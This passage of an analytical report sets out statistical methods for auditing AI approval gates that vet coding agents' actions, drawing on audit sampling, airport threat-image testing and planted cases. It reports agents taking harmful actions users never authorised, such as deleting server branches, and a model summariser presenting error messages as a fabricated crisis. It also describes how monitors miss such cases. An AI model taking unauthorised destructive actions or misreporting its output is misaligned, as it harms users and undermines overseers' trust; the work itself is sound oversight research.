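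Experts at Meta also examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This conclusion is more relevant to the quality of RADAR's review than the one-fiftieth figure, although it relies on hindsight. A stronger test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

The results suggest that Meta can find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble after automatic review. That may be all a company needs to know before it uses such a system. But if Meta started sending riskier changes through RADAR, the past incident rate would be a poor guide to the future rate.

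### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and only those that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

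A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at least this serious that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 with auto mode. About six of the flagged manual-approval sessions and seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would have slightly more harm overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

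Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for that kind of work and checks each command himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which an agent can damage a production database. That would make manual approval look worse even if people were the better reviewers. Agents also work for longer between interruptions in auto mode, which gives them more chances to do harm in a session and could bias the comparison in the other direction.

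The grading is also uncertain. Most of auto mode's misses in Anthropic's earlier analysis came from misjudging what the user had authorised, and a model has to judge much the same thing when grading on the second scale. If the grader makes the same mistake as the approver, it may record an unrequested action as one the user wanted. The comparison is still useful because it covers real work, unlike the test with 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode did better in both, but Anthropic's data on real sessions can't show how much of the difference comes from the approver.

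### A person reading the output

Harm can also go unnoticed in a system with many automatic checks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant system in which AI agents ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 checks that it was following its rules. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while the automatic indicators showed nothing wrong. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading or using the output caught about 70% of them.

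In one case, a fault put error messages among the notes that a model was supposed to summarise. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although no such crisis had happened at the AI company, and the system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine report. In another case, an agent saved its notes in a file that the software reserved for special instructions. For 13 hours, every reply to the user was blank, although each component was working as designed.

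The checks themselves could fail in the same way. Wu found that 67 of them had been running no code for months and reporting success each time. During the 60-day failure of backups to an external drive, the operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal.

Wu reviewed 15 of the failures to see whether the rule checks in place at the time could have caught them. The rule checks could not have fully caught any, though they might have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would block a recurrence of 13. In 12 cases, the original checks missed a kind of problem that nobody had thought to look for.

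The study can't show that people generally detect failures better than software does. Wu included only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so the failures those checks caught aren't counted. The 70% figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and the data leave out failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

An approval gate could have the same weakness, although none of these failures was a bad approval. A record that the approver ran, returned a verdict and gave a plausible reason doesn't show what happened to the things the approver was supposed to protect. After the branch deletion, someone who checked the server's list of branches might have noticed the loss the same day, if they remembered what should have been there.

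## Audit samples: how many approvals must be checked again

An organisation can check for failing review before anyone notices a missing branch by picking out past approvals and having somebody other than the approver examine them again. Financial auditors have long tested companies' controls this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of American public companies. Under its *AS 2201*, an auditor can't infer that a particular control works from finding no errors in the accounts, and must test the control directly.

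### What the auditor counts

Auditors usually test controls by attribute sampling, which estimates how often a yes-or-no event occurs, such as a payment going out without approval. The population is the full set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. The auditor takes a sample from it and counts the deviations, which are items where the control didn't operate as it should have. Before sampling, the auditor chooses a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would still justify relying on the control. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, suggests 5% or less for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more for one who also has other evidence. It also suggests accepting a 5% to 10% risk of trusting a control whose deviation rate exceeds the tolerable rate, which corresponds to a confidence level of 90% to 95%.

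A deviation in a financial audit is often a missing signature, though the PCAOB points out that a payment with no record of approval may still have been properly authorised. When the approver is a model, the software stores a verdict for every request, so a verdict is nearly always on record, even when it is wrong. An auditor who looked only for missing verdicts would pass almost any model. To be useful, the audit has to define a deviation as an approval that should have been a block.

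The auditor also has to choose the right population. An auditor can't find unrecorded debts by sampling a list of recorded ones, so the PCAOB suggests sampling later payments instead. Likewise, the verdict log omits actions that skipped the approver under a standing permission rule, so the auditor has to sample the commands that ran to find the bad ones. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British and Irish edition of the international standard on sampling, tells auditors to get evidence that the population is complete before they rely on a sample from it.

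### How large a clean sample has to be

Suppose a share *d* of approvals is bad. A random approval is then acceptable with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* random approvals are all acceptable with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a probability *C* of finding at least one bad approval needs (1 − *d*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the size of what auditors call a discovery sample:

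n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − d)

| Share of approvals that are bad | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For low rates at 95% confidence, the sample size *n* is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If an auditor checks 299 random approvals and finds nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad. In a similar PCAOB example, 60 items without a deviation can support a tolerable rate of 5%, but two or more deviations may be too many. To allow for one deviation at the same confidence and tolerable rate, an auditor needs 93 items.

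The FRC notes that the size of a population hardly affects the sample needed once the population is large. Auditing a model therefore takes far fewer checks than auditing the people it replaces. A model that handles 25,000 requests a day does the work of 500 people who handle 50 each. Checking 299 approvals for each person would take almost 150,000 checks, or about six days of their combined approvals. For the model, 299 checks are just over 1% of one day's approvals.

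### 25,000 requests a day

Unfortunately, a tolerable rate of 1% is far too high for most approval gates. Take a model that receives 25,000 requests a day, of which 0.2%, or 50, are bad. It misses 17% of those, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, and blocks 0.4% of acceptable requests. On an average day:

| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bad requests | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| 24,950 acceptable requests | 24,850 | 100 |

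Eight or nine of the nearly 24,900 approvals are bad, or about one in 2,900. An auditor would need to check about 8,800 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, the checks would take 293 hours.

A smaller audit could easily pass an approver that had stopped working. If the model allowed all 50 bad requests, only 0.2% of its approvals would be bad. An auditor checking 60 of them would find nothing wrong 89% of the time, and one checking 299 would find nothing wrong 55% of the time. A tolerable rate taken from accounting therefore doesn't work here. The auditor should instead set the rate by multiplying the highest miss rate the organisation can accept by the share of requests that are bad. But that share is usually unknown, and a cautiously low guess makes the sample larger.

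An approver with its usual 17% miss rate would produce about three bad approvals in a sample of 8,800, so finding one doesn't show that review has degraded. If the miss rate rose to 50%, the auditor would expect about nine. If the auditor raises an alarm at seven or more, it would sound about 3% of the time when the approver was working normally and about 78% of the time when its miss rate was 50%.

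To estimate the miss rate, the auditor also needs to know how many bad requests the approver blocked. There are only about 141 blocks a day, and one person could check them all in five hours. If the auditor finds three bad approvals in the sample and 41 or 42 correct blocks, the best estimate of the miss rate is 17%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 4% to 37%, because the sample contains only three bad approvals.

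Spreading the checks over a month means doing about 290 a day, but the result isn't known until the month ends. By then, an approver that misses half of the bad requests has allowed 750 of them.

Missing records are also a problem, because the PCAOB tells auditors to ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a deviation. In the branch-deletion case, an auditor without the user's messages couldn't tell whether the user meant the branches on the server. If 1% of approvals lacked this kind of context, those approvals would outnumber the truly bad ones by about 29 to one.

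### Checking risky approvals more often

The auditor can save work by looking where mistakes are more likely. Auto mode's reasoning stage releases many requests that the fast stage has flagged, and at the March error rates these releases contain most of the misses. Suppose the auditor checks half of the released requests and one in twenty of the approvals that the fast stage never flagged:

| | Approvals | Bad approvals | Share checked | Bad approvals found, on average |
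|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then released | 2,026 | 5.2 | 1 in 2 | 2.6 |
| Never flagged | 22,833 | 3.3 | 1 in 20 | 0.17 |

This sampling plan takes about 2,155 checks and has a 94% chance of finding at least one bad approval, compared with 52% for a simple random sample of the same size.

The raw results would overstate how often the approver fails, because the auditor deliberately checked a larger share of the requests where failures were most likely. To correct for this, each bad approval found among the released requests is counted as two, since the auditor checked half of those requests, and each one found among the rest is counted as twenty. On average, the weighted total is 8.5, the true number of bad approvals.

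On any one day, though, the weighted total can be far off. On about 85% of days the auditor finds no bad approvals in the never-flagged group, so the estimate leaves out that group's misses. On most of the other days the auditor finds exactly one, which adds twenty misses to the estimate. The standard error is about nine misses a day, hardly better than the ten from a simple random sample of the same size. With 8,800 random checks, the standard error would be about five. Risk-based sampling finds examples of bad approvals with relatively few checks, but in this case it barely improves the estimate of how many there are.

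The auditor needs to sample the never-flagged approvals too, because any type of error that both stages miss would be among them. Leaving them out would save another 1,142 checks, but weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of selection. The FRC requires that every item have a chance of selection, and it allows auditors to project results from one group only to that group.

Newer methods use a model's predictions to decide which items people should label. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sends people more of the items on which the models' predictions remain uncertain. This is efficient when the models are uncertain about the items they get wrong. If a model is confident about its worst mistakes, people will rarely see them, and each one they do find will carry a very large weight in the estimate. Rare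 events can also make the estimates unreliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe undercoverage on one dataset, meaning that the method's confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have, and attributes this to the difficulty of studying rare events with a limited number of labels.

### When errors come in clusters

Reading the context often takes longer than judging the action, so an auditor who has opened a session to check one approval may as well check the other 29. But those 30 approvals are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. If the reviewer was exhausted that afternoon, several of them may be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

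design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here *m* is the number of items the auditor checks in each cluster, and *r* is the correlation between errors within a cluster, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks.

Suppose an auditor of human reviewers checks 30 approvals from each of ten shifts, and *r* is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 checks give about as much information as 77 independent checks. If the auditor finds no deviations, they can rule out a deviation rate above about 3.8%, but not a rate of 2%.

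A model doesn't tire as a person does, so sampling its approvals in groups by shift would probably do less harm. Grouping them by kind of request could do much more harm, because a model that misreads one request to cancel a job will probably misread the next one like it. If the auditor picks ten kinds of request and checks 30 of each, with *r* at 0.9, the design effect is 27.1 and the 300 checks give only as much information as about 11 independent ones. Checking 300 different kinds once each would be far more informative.

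Drawing approvals at random from the whole log mostly avoids this problem, but it can leave out uncommon kinds of request. Suppose 125 of each day's approvals are job cancellations and five of those are bad, more than half of the approver's daily misses. A random sample of 299 approvals has a 22% chance of including no cancellations at all. If the auditor samples cancellations separately, 74 checks give a 95% chance of finding a bad approval, compared with 8,800 checks for the whole log. But the auditor has to think of cancellations first, and checking 74 approvals for each of 200 kinds of request would take 14,800 checks.

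Dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately is called stratification. People and models need different groups:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors cluster | Particular reviewers, long shifts, busy days | Kinds of request, versions of the approver |
| How to divide the sample | By reviewer and time | By kind of request and version |
| What to check after one bad approval | The reviewer's other approvals from that time | Similar requests that the same version allowed |

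The last row follows advice in the FRC's standard. When several deviations have something in common, such as the type of transaction or the period, the auditor may decide to examine every item with that feature. This works especially well for a model, because the auditor can search the log for similar requests and replay them, whereas a tired person's other mistakes may have only the time of day in common.

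The FRC lets auditors treat a deviation as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest of the population. For a model, that work could include replaying the request with different names and wording. If the model approves most of the variations, the bad approval wasn't a one-off, even if the vendor describes it as one.

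### Why auditors may test software less often

A program that refuses to pay an invoice unless it matches a purchase order does the same thing every time. A clerk who does the same job may be careful in March and careless in October, so an auditor has to check the clerk's work from across the year. The PCAOB reasons that fully automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns from human failure, and it allows a shortcut called benchmarking. The auditor tests the program once to establish a baseline and, in later years, can conclude without repeating those tests that the program still works.

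To use benchmarking, the auditor has to verify that the program hasn't changed since the baseline. The company also needs effective controls over who can change its software, who has access to it and how its computers run, and the auditor has to keep testing those controls. Benchmarking suits stable programs with a reliable record of when each version was built. The auditor must still eventually establish a new baseline, partly because the business may change even if the program doesn't. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts, which stops being effective when someone starts posting negative ones.

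Part of this reasoning holds for a language model, since it doesn't get tired either. If a company could keep the model, its instructions and the software around it unchanged, last month's audit would be a better guide to this month's approvals than it would be with a human approver.

But companies often can't keep the model from changing. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the vendor doesn't let customers modify, because changes are then unlikely. When a model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can still change it, so the customer's inability to modify it no longer shows that it has stayed the same.

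Even an unchanged model may give different verdicts on the same request, as auto mode's classifier did when Yang and colleagues repeated their test. An auditor can test an invoice-matching program with one invoice that matches and one that doesn't, but testing a model means estimating a rate, which takes more than one trial per request.

The largest difference is in the inputs. An invoice program reads a few fields, so an auditor can list most of the situations it will handle. A model approver reads whatever users and agents write, and a new agent may propose actions missing from the baseline. A model approver gets unfamiliar requests all the time, whereas an accounting program rarely gets inputs like the negative amounts in the PCAOB's example.

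Recent accounting guidance also suggests that benchmarking is a poor fit here. COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a framework that companies use to design internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts generative AI, whose outputs are probabilistic, with the rule-based software robots covered by COSO's earlier guidance. It recommends periodic retesting, and logging the model version, prompts and settings wherever the AI affects something significant. In one of its examples, an AI system posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence in a match is above a set threshold. Several people must approve any change to that threshold, and the results are then sampled.

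COSO also suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change, so that companies set acceptable ranges for several kinds of error instead of a simple pass or fail. Auditors already accept something similar for people, since AS 2201 allows a control to be effective even if it sometimes fails. Auditors can best treat a model approver as very consistent within a version, but a version may be replaced without notice. They therefore need a fresh sample for each version, and smaller samples in between to catch new kinds of request. If each version needs 299 checks, twelve updates a year require 3,588 checks, which is still far fewer than 500 human approvers would require.

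### Auditors who make mistakes

These figures are right only if the auditor recognises every bad approval in the sample. The PCAOB warns that auditors may fail to recognise errors in documents they have examined, and checking every item wouldn't fix that. People also tend to overlook rare targets, as in the baggage-image experiment, and bad approvals in the 25,000-request example are rarer than the targets in that experiment. If an auditor misses 30% of the bad approvals, the sample has to grow from 8,800 to about 12,500.

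False alarms distort the results even more. Suppose the auditor recognises 80% of bad approvals (the sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of acceptable ones (the specificity). In a sample of 8,800, the auditor would flag two or three bad approvals and about 88 acceptable ones. The auditor would then estimate that about 1% of approvals are bad, when the true rate is 0.034%.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem, originally for medical screening tests:

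true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 1.027%, the top of the fraction is 0.027% and the bottom is 0.79, which gives the right answer of 0.034%. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the auditor's real specificity were 98.9% and the formula still used 99%, the corrected rate would come out at about 0.16%, nearly five times too high. Measuring the specificity precisely enough to prevent this would take around a million approvals already known to be acceptable.

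When bad approvals are this rare, it's better to have a more careful person recheck everything the auditor flagged, about 90 approvals. This removes the false alarms directly. The organisation can then divide the number of confirmed bad approvals by the auditor's sensitivity to account for the ones the auditor missed.

The correction works better when bad items are common, as they often are when models grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Without correction, this judge's scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With about 200 human-labelled examples and a raw score of 30%, the corrected score has a confidence interval about ten percentage points wide. That is precise enough for comparing many systems,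 but the interval's width is nearly 300 times the rate of bad approvals in the 25,000-request example.

Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected model judge is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. According to their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right at least 85% of the time if half of the items are bad, and about 99.97% of the time if 0.034% are bad. Even for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, where neither outcome is rare, none of the seven judges they tested did better than human labels alone, though the strongest came close. On an easier set of comparisons, a smaller model did better than human labels alone.

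### A few human labels and many from a model

A company can also have a model check every approval and use a small human sample to correct the model's results. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate works out as:

estimate = H + λ(M_rest − M_sample)

*H* is the share of approvals in the sample that people found bad, *M_sample* is the share of the same sample that the model labeled bad, and *M_rest* is the share of the remaining approvals that it labeled bad. The number λ sets how much weight the model gets. If λ is fixed in advance and people chose their sample at random, the estimate is right on average even when the model is biased.

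Suppose an approver allows 4,000 job cancellations in a month. People check 400 of them and find 4% bad. A model flags 5.5% of the same 400 as bad and 6% of the other 3,600. With λ at 1, the estimate is 4% + (6% − 5.5%) = 4.5%. The model's tendency to flag too many cancels out because it affects both of the model's figures.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model agrees with people. Suppose both flagged 14 of the 400, people alone flagged two, and the model alone flagged eight. With λ at 1, the estimate is as precise as one from about 495 human checks. With λ at 0.57, about the best value here, the estimate is 4.3% and is as precise as one from about 780 human checks. If the model's labels carried no information, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) gives formulas for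 how many human labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the model's labels carry no information.

The two corrections fail under different conditions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of bad items differs between the human-labelled set and the set being studied, as it would if the labels came from last year. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, so long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

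A model judge's error rates may change depending on whose answers it is marking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two model judges mark biology answers from two other models. Each judge's score was its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, so guessing would score 0 and perfect marking 1. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but 0.09 on the second's. Using a single correction for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

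An update to an approver could mislead an auditor in the same way. Suppose 4% of the cancellations the old version approved were bad and the auditor recognised 80% of those, so the observed rate was 3.2%. The new version makes subtler mistakes. Now 6% of approved cancellations are bad, but the auditor recognises only 40% of them, so the observed rate falls to 2.4%. An auditor who still assumed 80% sensitivity would estimate that the true rate had fallen from 4% to 3%, when it had risen to 6%. The organisation would have to measure the auditor's sensitivity again for the new version. If the auditor is a model that shares the approver's mistakes, its sensitivity to them may be close to zero.

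Measuring sensitivity requires bad approvals that somebody has already identified. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points, the organisation needs about 60 of them. To find that many by checking random approvals in the 25,000-request example, it would have to check about 180,000, more than the approver approves in a week.

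## Planted cases with known answers

An organisation that needs 60 bad approvals can write its own test cases instead of searching 180,000 real approvals. A planted case is a test case with a known right answer, placed among real cases. If the approver allows 17 out of 100 bad planted cases, the best estimate of its miss rate is 17%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 26%. The random audit of 8,800 approvals gave a wider interval, from 4% to 37%.

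Planting bad items also makes it possible to calculate a catch rate without knowing how many real ones there are. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched open-source software for security flaws. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, or 86% (Ghanem 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, but a catch rate can't be calculated for those because the total number of real flaws is unknown.

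### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have long planted test cases through threat image projection. While a screener checks X-ray images of bags, the software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software shows whether it added the image. If it did, the screener checks the bag's X-ray again without the fake threat. If it didn't, staff search the bag.

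The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, forbids giving screeners any hint that a fake threat is coming. Afterwards, the software must display a message when they have caught or missed one, or raised an alarm when none was shown. Screeners log in under their own identifiers, and the system must be able to store their results for at least a year. Systems that show a complete picture of another bag with a weapon inside need enough pictures that a screener shouldn't see the same one twice in 12 months.

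Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) published the largest study of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners checked at one European airport over four years. The software aimed to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. With about 100 planted images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. Raising that share to 90%, which is preferable when a low score can send someone for retraining, took between 357 and 728 images per screener. The average screener checked 345 in half a year.

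The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 of these covert tests with the screeners' scores on planted images. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones. The planted-image scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but somewhat overstated how well they detected real items.

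Screeners at this airport knew that the software was testing them, but not when. Some fake threats are recognizable as fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 600 planted images, and after a correction for how the images were chosen, 34% looked artificial or showed something no terrorist would do. These flaws appeared in 65% of threats added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those added to bags. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find. They estimate that without this clue, the airport's measured miss rate would rise only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

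Planting also changes how people work. Screeners see threats more often, which should help them notice threats, and they get feedback they would rarely get otherwise. But when a screener flags a real bomb, they first learn that the software didn't plant it, and Buser and colleagues warn that some may then assume the bag is safe. Some screeners also dislike the system, and *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018) describes how its unforeseen effects can increase workers' resistance. None of these effects apply to a model approver that runs afresh on every request. Planting measures its miss rate without changing it, unless someone uses the results to improve the approver.

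### Test pieces for machines

Airports check their automated detectors differently. The US Transportation Security Administration uses machines to search checked bags for explosives. To calibrate each machine, staff run a kit of items of various densities through it and confirm that the screen displays the kit correctly. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office, points out that a machine can pass this test after it has become worse at detecting explosives.

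In 2015 and 2016, the government took some explosive-trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in a laboratory. Some units of both types no longer met the requirements for detection, false alarms or both. One trace detector's detection rate was far below the required level. Officials blamed poor maintenance, but TSA had no routine test at airports that would have revealed the problem. The agency later said it couldn't test deployed machines with live explosives or simulants and planned to measure the performance of their components instead. In August 2023, GAO still hadn't closed its recommendation for regular checks.

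A company could make the same mistake with a model approver. Suppose that every morning its software sends the approver a command to erase a whole disk and confirms that the approver blocks it. This shows that the approver is running and still recognises an obvious danger, but not whether it would catch a branch deletion that the user never authorised. Unlike TSA, the company can easily run the harder test, because a dangerous command does no damage if nobody executes it.

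### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have to test their analysts regularly, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that these open tests may overstate accuracy, partly because analysts may behave differently during them. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore adds blind tests, in which staff make up evidence and submit it as an ordinary case. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes this process for six of the laboratory's sections.

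Planted cases accumulate slowly. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 144 blind fingerprint cases over about two and a half years, or roughly five a month. In firearms, Houston's examiners completed 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021, making 570 determinations with no unsatisfactory results. If the 570 were independent, the error rate would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But determinations from one case share the same evidence, and if each case counts only once, the limit is 5.7%.

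The firearms examiners also answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer, and none of these answers counted as errors. Approvers like Kiro's can similarly refer a request to the user. If the owner counts every referral as correct, an approver could get a perfect score by referring every request.

### Same command, different permission

Testing a model is much easier than testing a laboratory. The model's owner can replay thousands of planted requests in an afternoon, without affecting live work, and repeat the test on every new version. The owner can also use matched pairs of requests that are identical except for what the user has authorised, whereas a person given both requests would probably notice that they were a test.

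The branch deletion makes a simple pair:

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wrote | "Delete my old local branches. Leave the server alone." | "Delete my old branches, and delete login-fix and old-search from the server too." |
| The agent's command | Delete login-fix and old-search from the server | The same |
| Right verdict | Block | Allow |

An approver that judges only the command will give the same verdict twice, so it must get one of the two wrong. To get both right, it has to use the user's message. Suppose the owner tests 100 pairs like this one, with different commands, and gets these results:

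| | B allowed | B blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **A blocked** | 55 pairs | 10 pairs |
| **A allowed** | 30 pairs | 5 pairs |

The approver got both verdicts right in 55 of the 100 pairs. It missed the bad request in 35, a miss rate of 35%, and blocked the acceptable one in 15, a false-block rate of 15%. In 40 pairs it gave both requests the same verdict, which suggests that the user's words had too little effect. The remaining 5 pairs, where both verdicts were wrong, help check whether the correct pairs were luck. An approver that ignored the user and blocked 60% of commands at random would get both verdicts right in about 24 pairs and both wrong in about 24.

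Paired cases also reveal when an approver blocks everything, as Claude Opus 5.5 did at auto mode's reasoning stage, because such an approver wrongly blocks the acceptable request in each pair.

The owner can also make pairs of cases that should get the same verdict because they differ only in something irrelevant, such as a file name. Ghanem cites a study of GPT-4, now an old model, in which trivial renaming changed, in about one case in six, its judgement of whether code was vulnerable.

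A pair of requests is a fair test only if the approver sees the information that distinguishes them, such as the scope sentences in Yang and colleagues' replays. Without that information, the approver can only guess, as in SudoBench.

### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose an approver has been missing 10% of one kind of bad request, and its owner wants to notice if the miss rate rises to 20%. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A standard approximation gives the number of planted cases:

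n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here *p₀* is the old miss rate and *p₁* is the new one. The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 69 planted cases.

An owner who plants 70 cases would expect seven misses at the old rate and could raise an alarm at 12 or more. That threshold would give a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect the rise about 77% of the time, slightly less than planned because the threshold has to be a whole number of misses.

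The calculation assumes that the owner already knows the old rate. If the owner has to measure both periods, each needs about 157 cases for the same one-sided test, or about 200 for a two-sided test that can also detect an improvement. A person who reviews 50 requests a day, 3% of them planted, would need about a year of working days to get through two periods of 200 planted cases, while a model can review all 400 in minutes.

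Running the same cases through both versions of a model saves more work. Suppose that, out of all the cases, the new version misses 12% that the old one caught and catches 2% that the old one missed. The miss rate has again risen by ten percentage points, but about 108 cases are enough for the two-sided test. Because each case is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between two sets can't affect the result.

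Smaller changes take many more cases to detect. A rise from 10% to 12% takes about 1,470, which is still practical with a model if someone can write that many. Replaying a few cases many times is no substitute for writing more. If the verdicts on one case have a correlation of 0.9, then by the design-effect formula, ten replays of each of 70 cases are equivalent to about 77 independent cases.

The owner should also expect false alarms. Testing 20 kinds of request after each of 12 updates makes 240 tests a year, and at a 4% false-alarm rate, about ten of them would raise an alarm when nothing had changed. Repeating those ten with fresh cases would rule out most of the false alarms.

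### An observer tested with deliberate faults

A person had caught most of the hidden failures in Wu's personal-assistant system. In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate part of that person's work with an observer that reads the system's output each day and looks for errors presented as real content. Five fixed rules search for patterns from past failures, such as error codes in a news summary. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text, and the software discards any evidence the model cites that doesn't appear word for word in the text. Testing the observer raises the same problems as testing a model approver, although the observer doesn't approve actions.

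Wu first tried the rules on 14 outputs with known answers. The rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of the four acceptable outputs, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. For each known failure, Wu then switched off the rule that had caught it, and the failure got through. This confirmed that the test would show if one of those rules broke.

An owner could do something similar with a model approver by removing the instructions about consent from its prompt. The approver should then miss more of the planted cases about consent. If it doesn't, either the instructions have no effect or the cases don't test them.

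To guard against wishful thinking, Wu looked at the trial data only after writing down the conditions for letting the observer send real alerts, and read the live results only after fixing the rules of analysis. The observer raised no alarms in the 26-day trial or on the 12 recorded days that followed, when alerts were switched on. Wu therefore reported its live precision (the share of its alarms that were right) as undefined, as those rules required.

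Those quiet days could mean that there were no failures or that the observer couldn't catch them. Wu had planted faults only in offline tests. Planting one fake failure a day in the live output would have tested the observer twelve times.

The observer also had ten silent failures of its own, and by Wu's account its ordinary operation caught none of them. Its tests wrote invented failures into the real history for about two months. It read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact text and reported that the text was cut off. The setting that was supposed to turn on alerts never reached the program, which Wu discovered just before relying on it. On the first day with alerts on, the reports showed the observer's verdicts as affecting the system's quality score, but the software added the verdicts too late to change it.

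Offline tests would not have shown the last two faults, because the rules worked. A planted failure in the live output could have revealed both. Offline tests of an approval gate can miss faults in the same way. Replay tests the model, but a real request may skip the model because of a standing permission, or reach it without an earlier message from the user. The owner therefore also needs to send a few planted requests through the live gate, with the software set to discard the planted action if the approver allows it.

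### When planted cases mislead

People who write test cases tend to make the danger clear because they need to be sure of the right answer. Auto mode's miss rate was much higher when the danger was less clear, so a set of clear cases can make an approver look better than it is. An approver may also miss more of an agent's own mistakes than mistakes someone else wrote, especially if the agent and approver are similar models. Ghanem proposes measuring and comparing the two miss rates. The best remedy is to build test cases from real requests, including bad approvals found in audits, and change as little as possible. The owner can then check whether the approver catches about the same share of real bad requests as planted ones, as the airport did with its covert tests.

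Planted cases can also leak. Average scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, and they couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. A model may have seen published test cases in training, and depending on the contract, a vendor may also train on cases the owner sends to its servers. It helps to keep the cases private and write new ones for each version of the model. To check for a leak, the owner can run two versions on both old and fresh cases. If the earlier version misses 16% of each set, while the later one misses 4% of the old cases and 16% of the fresh ones, the later version has probably learned the old cases.

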